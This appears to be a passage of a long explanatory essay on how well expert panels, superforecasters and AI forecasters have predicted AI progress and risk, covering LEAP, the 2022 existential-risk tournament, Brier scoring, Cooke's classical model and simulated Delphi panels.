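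LEAP asked directly for the probability of its events, which avoids the five boxes but isn't neutral either. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute admits in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to get forecasts of very unlikely events. In one earlier survey, the public's median estimate of such a risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the phrasing changed. To measure the effect on experts, organisers would have to give each format to a random half of the same panel.

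### Does faster progress cause the added risk?

LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the chance is more than twelve times as high if progress is rapid. These are conditional forecasts, and the worlds where progress turns out to be rapid may differ from the others in more than speed. The forecasts therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1%.

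Suppose that an arms race between governments makes AI progress faster and also makes developers careless. Suppose too that speed by itself has no effect on the risk:

| | Arms race | No arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the worlds with rapid progress | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the worlds with slow progress | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2050, at either speed | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The chance of catastrophe given rapid progress is then 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 5%. Given slow progress, it is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1%. These match LEAP's medians exactly, but in this imaginary case a government that slowed AI down without ending the race would not reduce the chance of catastrophe.

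The example is extreme, and speed probably does matter. Both the optimists and the pessimists on LEAP wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is a sensible causal argument. But the fivefold ratio doesn't measure the size of that effect, and could even understate it. If governments allowed rapid progress only where safety research had gone well, the scenarios with fast progress would also have better safeguards, and the ratio would understate the danger of speed itself.

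The same caution applies to the AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each model to assume that the best score on an index of AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. The models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42. Greater capabilities might themselves raise the risk, or the higher score might only be a sign of something else that does, such as heavier spending in an AI race.

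Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains the problem with an American election. The economy might do worse after a Democratic victory than after a Republican one because a recession under a Republican president had helped the Democrats win. The article suggests adding the likely common causes to the question. A panel could estimate the risk for slow and rapid progress, each with and without a race. In the imaginary case above, the experts would answer 5.5% for both worlds with a race and 0.5% for both without one, which would show clearly that they blamed the race.

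Ten yes/no factors make 1,024 combinations. People can't answer that many questions, but AI forecasters can, and at least one company already uses a similar approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing how well AI systems can make causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what difference it makes.

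## How accurate have expert panels on AI been?

When two panels give different numbers for the risk from AI, a record of past accuracy would help readers decide which to trust. Researchers have begun to build such a record for forecasts of what AI can do, but they have almost none for forecasts of the harm it causes.

### The Brier score

Organisers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25.

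Murphy and colleagues use this score for LEAP's yes/no questions because forecasters can expect to do best by writing down what they believe. If a person believes the chance is p but answers q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The answer affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 20% but writes 5% can expect a score 0.0225 worse. This incentive to answer honestly weakens if only the top few forecasters win large prizes, because an extreme forecast then offers a better chance of coming first.

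A Brier score depends both on calibration and on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, so a less well calibrated forecaster can get a better score. Suppose five out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another gives 90% to the five that happen and 10% to the five that don't. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because the events given 90% happened every time, but has a much better score of 0.01.

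Measuring a panel's calibration takes many questions. If the events that a panel rates at 60% happen 70% of the time, organisers need about 80 such events before the ten-point difference is as large as the margin of error. They need more if the events depend on each other, as most events in AI do.

The older Pew and Elon canvassings are hard to score this way because respondents agreed or disagreed with predictions without giving probabilities. Some predictions were also vague. For example, people could still argue about whether the "devastating attack" in the 2004 canvassing happened before the prediction's deadline.

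### The tournament of 2022

The most useful record so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

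By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
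| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster can give a low probability to something that happens, but if these figures are the chances of AI doing at least this well, that forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because results should fall above the forecaster's median as often as below it. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters did about once in a thousand times, and as low as the experts did about once in 25. But the questions weren't independent, since a single wrong assumption about language models could have caused all four misses. So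 the table is strong evidence that both groups underestimated AI in those three years, but weaker evidence that they always will.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts apparently expected faster technical change in general than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

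Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

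Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench as the exception, with a median forecast 20 percentage points too low. Judging by their comments, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The second group may have been right about the models' abilities but underestimated companies' willingness to publish high scores.

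### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

No one can check before 2100 whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of extinction risk, so the tournament's organisers hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions instead. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, readers would have had a reason to prefer low estimates, whatever they thought of the arguments.

The organisers found that correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives readers little reason to trust the superforecasters' estimate over the experts', or the other way round. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, and they may not be as accurate on questions about the end of the century.

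A correlation near zero could appear even if forecasting skill helps with long-term questions. With only 38 questions, luck makes up a large part of each person's score, which weakens the observed correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √r, where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If r is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2. The participants may also have been too similar in skill for differences to show, since the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

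Taken alone, the AI questions give readers some reason to lean towards the experts' estimate of extinction risk, which was the higher one at 3%. The experts came closer on all four measures of AI progress, and people who underestimate what AI will be able to do may also underestimate how dangerous it will be. But a person could have predicted the olympiad medal correctly and still think that developers will keep such systems under control. The two groups also differ in much more than their views of AI progress.

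More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2030

LEAP's best-known test so far comes from mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In LEAP's second wave, in 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the other six or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

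In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof and that another model then wrote it out in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with the company's Claude model. Specialists in Lean certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

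Most people would now answer the LEAP question with "yes", but under its written rules it resolves to "no" unless the Clay institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a "yes" also requires most of a panel of five mathematicians to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

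The AI's contribution probably won't be the obstacle. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together, and Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him. The timetable is harder to meet. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution until at least two years after a qualifying outlet publishes it, and only if mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Even if OpenAI's announcement had counted as publication, the institute could not have considered the proof before September 2028.

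LEAP also had a version of the question with a deadline at the end of 2027. Unless the Forecasting Research Institute accepts a less formal statement from Clay, that version will resolve to "no", more than a year after AI solved the problem. For the 2030 version to resolve to "yes", a qualifying outlet has to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and Clay then has to act quickly. Clay took seven years with the Poincaré conjecture. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the prize rules date from before AI and that Clay hasn't decided what to do, as reported in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* In early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Forecasting Research Institute had resolved any version of the question.

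In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP report, explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. If the 2027 version resolves to "no", Mayland's Brier score for it will be 0.0004, which is almost perfect. Someone who correctly expected a proof but ignored the rule and gave 90% would score 0.81.

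### What one question can show about calibration

If the 2030 version resolves to "yes", the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it resolves to "no", the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16. Neither result would show whether LEAP's experts are well calibrated, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

A single result is still some evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the events LEAP rates at 20% happen 20% of the time or 60% of the time. If one such event happens, the reader should raise the probability of the 60% rate from 50% to 75%, because the event was three times as likely under that rate. But this reasoning works only if the reader chose the question before knowing the answer, and people are discussing the Millennium question because its result was surprising. If a panel correctly gave ten independent events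 a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and reporters would probably write about that one.

The speed of the result is more surprising than the result itself. If an expert spread the 20% evenly over the period to the end of 2030, only about 4 percentage points would fall in the first 13 months, roughly the time between the forecast and OpenAI's announcement. If the expert also allowed for Clay's two-year wait, the proof would have to come by the end of 2028, which raises the figure to about 6 points. A second proof followed within three months. The panel evidently didn't expect AI to become this good at mathematics this quickly. But the medians don't show how much of the remaining 80% came from doubts about AI and how much from doubts about Clay's conditions. Mayland suspected that the conditions had lowered some people's forecasts.

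### Other LEAP forecasts

Results on two other LEAP questions with deadlines at the end of 2026 also suggest that experts underestimated AI progress. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

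The panel's error was less serious than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three in total, and none had solved more than one. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 meant about two problems, and a few lucky solutions could change the score a lot. The score was still more than double that forecast before 2026 had begun.

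The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked for forecasts of METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can do with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published its result of about three hours for the Anthropic model. The record had risen by most of the amount the panel expected for the year, with more than seven months left, although panelists who answered in the last few days of the survey could already have seen the result.

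### Learning or instability?

A panel that has been too cautious should raise its forecasts as evidence comes in, and LEAP's did. In the eighth wave, panelists again answered the question about AI's level of importance by 2040, about nine months after the first time. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two answers of the people who took part both times:

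| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8.

Several things suggest that the upward shift in forecasts reflected learning. AI had done better on tests than the panels expected, so raising the forecasts was reasonable, and the increase was modest for a question about 2040. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most in the 2022 tournament, also made the largest revision, which halved the gap between them and the experts. They had even come to expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did, with a median year of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts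 and 2037 for the public.

Individual answers were less consistent than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% (about 40 people) moved up by more than one level and 11% (about 29) moved down by more than one. If these large changes had been random, with either direction equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. Everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI progress, so it is hard to see what could have persuaded 29 well-informed people that AI would matter much less. Some may have had good reasons, but others had probably forgotten their earlier answer and guessed again.

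The institute could measure this instability by comparing the panel's revisions with its loss of uncertainty. If a forecaster is consistent, the square of a revision should equal, on average, the fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty about an event given probability p. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and expects new evidence to move this to either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. The squared revision is 0.2² = 0.04 either way. The forecaster's uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and falls to an average of (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, also a difference of 0.04. If a panel's squared revisions over many questions average more than the fall in its uncertainty, the excess is noise.

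Consistent forecasters also can't expect to revise in a particular direction, because that expectation would be a reason to revise now. One upward shift is normal after surprising news, but repeated shifts in the same direction suggest that people are adjusting too slowly. Answers to the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues moved towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023, the tournament's participants underestimated AI, and LEAP's panel has now moved upwards too. These were mostly different people, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but it suggests that panels have been revising their forecasts in the right direction but too late. The institute will never resolve the question about 2040, so nobody will be able to check whether the new answers to it are more accurate than the old ones.

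### Capability and harm

Nearly all the forecasts scored so far concern what AI can do. Of the tournament's 38 questions, the ones on AI were about benchmarks and other signs of progress. Some of the others dealt with nuclear weapons and bioweapons, but not with harm caused by AI.

The closest thing to a test of expert forecasts about AI's dangers is a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025. Most of the experts had expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it crossed it in early 2025. Respondents also thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would gain a dangerous capability, but we can't tell from this whether they were right about the risk of an epidemic, which may never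 happen even if their estimate was correct.

Scores are also a poor way to compare forecasts of very unlikely events. The tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, the median expert's 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% will get 0.00001. A 50% forecast on a single other yes-or-no question gets 0.25, nearly 300 times the difference between those two scores.

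Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms are easier to check. For example, LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses in 2031 could be compared with the FBI's annual figures. But the experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, so the institute will first have to decide which occurred.

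## Can a panel's judgements of AI risk be calibrated?

To calibrate a panel's judgements of AI risk, its organisers need to compare its probabilities with known outcomes. They can't do this for catastrophes, because too few have happened. They can only test their experts on other questions and hope that the results carry over.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke published the best-known method, the classical model, in 1991. Before experts judge the quantities that matter, they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values fall in the lowest bin, 45% in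 each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should land in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The second line compares T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how T would vary by chance for a perfectly calibrated expert. The score is therefore approximately the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly.

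Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and five true values land in each of the middle bins. Then T = 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) = 2.1, and the score is 0.55. Here are three other invented experts beside this one:

| Expert | Lowest bin | Second | Third | Highest bin | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Slightly cautious | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
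| Guesses too low | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 11.2 | 0.01 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Nobody can score more than 0.83 with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer bin.

Experts could stay well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. This score is the average of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the seed questions, where rₖ is the fraction of the range of possible values that bin k covers. If values can run from 0 to 100, always answering 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04, and always answering 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

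An expert's weight in the panel is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the slightly cautious expert gave the wide ranges and the overconfident expert gave the narrow ones, the products would be 0.020 and 0.002, so the cautious expert would have about ten times the influence. Organisers also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and they choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score.

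Cooke and his colleague Goossens compared this method with equal weights in 45 studies, and it scored higher in 44. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they judged the results with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fairer test would set the weights with some of the questions and score the results on the rest.

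Ten questions are also very few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that organisers would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

For AI, the worst problem may be that the seed questions depend on each other. The formula counts ten misses as ten separate pieces of evidence, but they may all have one cause. This may have happened with the misses on AI in the 2022 tournament. In Calleo's simulations of dependent questions, the classical score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, rather than the 5% it should have.

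Calleo suggests correcting for this by using the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, by the baseline estimates. At a similar rate, ten questions would be equivalent to about six, and the score of the expert who guesses too low would rise from 0.01 to 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.05, that expert would be excluded without the correction and included with it. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

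### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to improve the experts' answers instead of reweighting them. Experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss the group's answers without aiming for consensus, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the results. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

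That study used the protocol to ask cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully. The experts saw the hardest task that an imaginary AI model could solve on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks to link benchmark results to real risks. Two panels did this, and their average estimates for the same task typically differed by about 17 percentage points, so even with the protocol, the estimates depend partly on who is on the panel.

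*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the protocol part of a larger calculation. For a given type of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success causes. Experts give a best estimate and a range for each factor. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

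Breaking a risk into factors makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If a risk is the product of four factors and each estimate is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two, some cancel out and the result is typically off by a factor of four. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every dependence takes a lot of work, though, because ten factors have 45 pairs.

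The protocol also doesn't show whether the experts' estimates are right. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applied the method to ransomware, one expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for AI models of very different ability. Organisers can catch such mistakes by checking answers against each other, but the paper acknowledges that consistent answers can still be far from the truth.

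### Scenarios tied to indicators

Organisers can also link a distant scenario to events whose outcomes will be known sooner. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 experts and professional forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly advanced AI arrived, how many developers had it, and whether labs and countries cooperated. The experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The group then identified policies that might affect the 20 or so most important developments and wrote forecasting questions about them. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more thought or more forecasters might easily have changed them.

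The method relies on Bayes' rule. Suppose a panel gives a dangerous scenario a 10% chance. It also gives a warning sign a 60% chance of appearing by 2027 if the world is heading for that scenario, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the sign appears, the probability of the scenario should rise to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%.

An indicator is useful only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. In one of the workshop's stories, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, before an international pause on training larger models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but it could easily have done so in the other scenarios too, so the release was little evidence that a pause would follow.

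Even with well-chosen indicators, organisers can't test the panel's most important judgements. The panel in the example gives the sign a probability of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. Organisers can check many such forecasts for calibration, but not the 60% and the 20% behind them, because in 2027 nobody will know which scenario the world is heading for. A panel that said 24% in both cases would do equally well on the indicator, but seeing the sign wouldn't change its view of the danger.

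### AI forecasters

By mid-2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own benchmark, which mixes questions about data series such as share prices with questions from prediction markets. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

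Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model could see. A system that copies the market will look accurate but won't help with questions that have no market.

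The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its complaint about old human forecasts is fair. A Metaculus tournament in early 2026 avoided that problem by having ten professionals and the leading bots answer the same 99 questions. The professionals' combined forecasts beat the bots' by 1.25 points, a gap that could easily have been luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Then, on 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

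For AI risk, AI forecasters are attractive mostly because they are cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Organisers could ask an AI forecaster hundreds of related questions, too many for any human panel, and check the answers for contradictions.

But the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, while forecasts of AI risk usually look years ahead and depend on conditions such as rapid progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in late 2026.

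AI forecasters, like human panels, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because the system raises all its AI forecasts without working out the consequences.

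### Simulated experts

While an AI forecaster tries to predict an event, a simulated panel uses language models to imitate a Delphi and estimate something nobody can observe, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack would succeed. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give one language model five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. A language model acting as mediator summarises the simulated experts' answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their estimates.

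The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers. They took the published results of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one success rate at a time, and asked the simulated experts to estimate it. With two leading models, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The ranges the simulated experts gave were much less reliable, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

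Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts. The simulated panels mostly agreed with the humans near known baselines, and less so at greater distances from those baselines. For the melting of ice sheets by 2300 under strong warming, the estimates of two simulated panels running on different models differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows which estimate is right, so even agreement with the human experts would have been weak evidence of accuracy.

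Five simulated experts also provide much less than five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the mediator's summary reduced this to 0.5. Answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after the summary. Close agreement is therefore a poor sign of accuracy, as with the simulated economists in *Prompting for Policy*. Organisers would do better to compare several models than to add more roles.

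A simulated panel is more useful for finding faults in a question before humans see it. The briefing for one ransomware question gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the payment, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. The researchers could read the reasoning, correct the wording and ask again. After the correction, one panel's answers came within 6% of the human median.

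### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

All these methods test experts on events that happen often or soon, and assume that the results also hold for events that are rare or have never happened. There are several reasons to think that forecasters who are accurate about the first kind may still be badly wrong about the second.

People become well calibrated through feedback. A forecaster who says 90% too often finds out within months and learns to say 80%. Nobody has received such feedback on AI catastrophes. Good forecasters also tend to start from past records, which doesn't help with an unprecedented event and may be one reason they expected too little progress in AI.

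Skill at telling 60% from 70% may also have little to do with telling 1% from 0.1%, which takes many more events to check. Suppose a panel gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 5% if the panel is right and 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, so seeing none would suggest that the panel's estimate was too high. Nobody can run this check on forecasts that AI will destroy civilisation, because there will never be 300 independent chances for it to happen, and nobody could collect more data after the first time it did.

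It is unclear even whether a panel's estimates of AI risk should be raised or lowered. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how a correction can work in another field. The group, which monitors American democracy, publishes its experts' median forecasts beside versions adjusted for the panel's pessimism. If AI experts are too pessimistic in the same way, organisers should lower the experts' estimates of catastrophe. But AI experts have underestimated how fast AI improves, which might be a reason to raise those estimates. The available evidence doesn't show which correction to use, or whether the two should cancel out.

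Anyone who rejects the high estimates as untested has the same reason to doubt the low ones, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

Tests on ordinary questions are still worth running, because a panel can fail them. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on questions with known answers as a necessary condition, so failing is a good reason to reject a panel's estimate, though passing doesn't prove the estimate right. Tests can also limit how much of a forecast remains guesswork. Suppose one route to catastrophe has four steps, and a panel with a good record on similar events gives the first three, in order, chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is 10%, so even if nobody has any idea about the fourth step, this route can contribute at most 10% to the total risk. The panel couldn't have defended that limit without the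 tests, although it doesn't cover other routes.

### What could 2030 show about the Delphi's estimates?

The MIT and Queensland Delphi offers an unusual chance to check estimates of catastrophe, because its five-year period ends in September 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%, and the other six were above 5%. If we take the lowest values that fit this description, the expected number of risks that lead to catastrophe is

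18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

This average doesn't depend on whether the risks are related, but the chance that none of them leads to catastrophe does. If the risks are independent, that chance is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%.

Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated. In a hypothetical example, AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be very dangerous. If it does, 18 risks each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other six each have a 25% chance. If it doesn't, none of them can cause one. Each risk's overall probability is still 10% or 5%, and the expected number of catastrophes is still 2.1, but the chance of no catastrophe is now 80%.

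The next table shows what five years without an event would imply in each case. It compares the Delphi's minimum values with a rival view that the true chances are a tenth as large, with both assumed equally likely at the start.

| | Independent risks | Strongly correlated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no catastrophe if the Delphi's values are right | 11% | 80% |
| Chance of no catastrophe if they are ten times too high | 81% | 98% |
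| Probability of the rival view after a quiet five years | 88% | 55% |

Five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the experts had overestimated the danger if the risks were independent, but very little evidence if they were strongly correlated. The organisers could still ask the same experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, although the answers would now reflect events since 2025.

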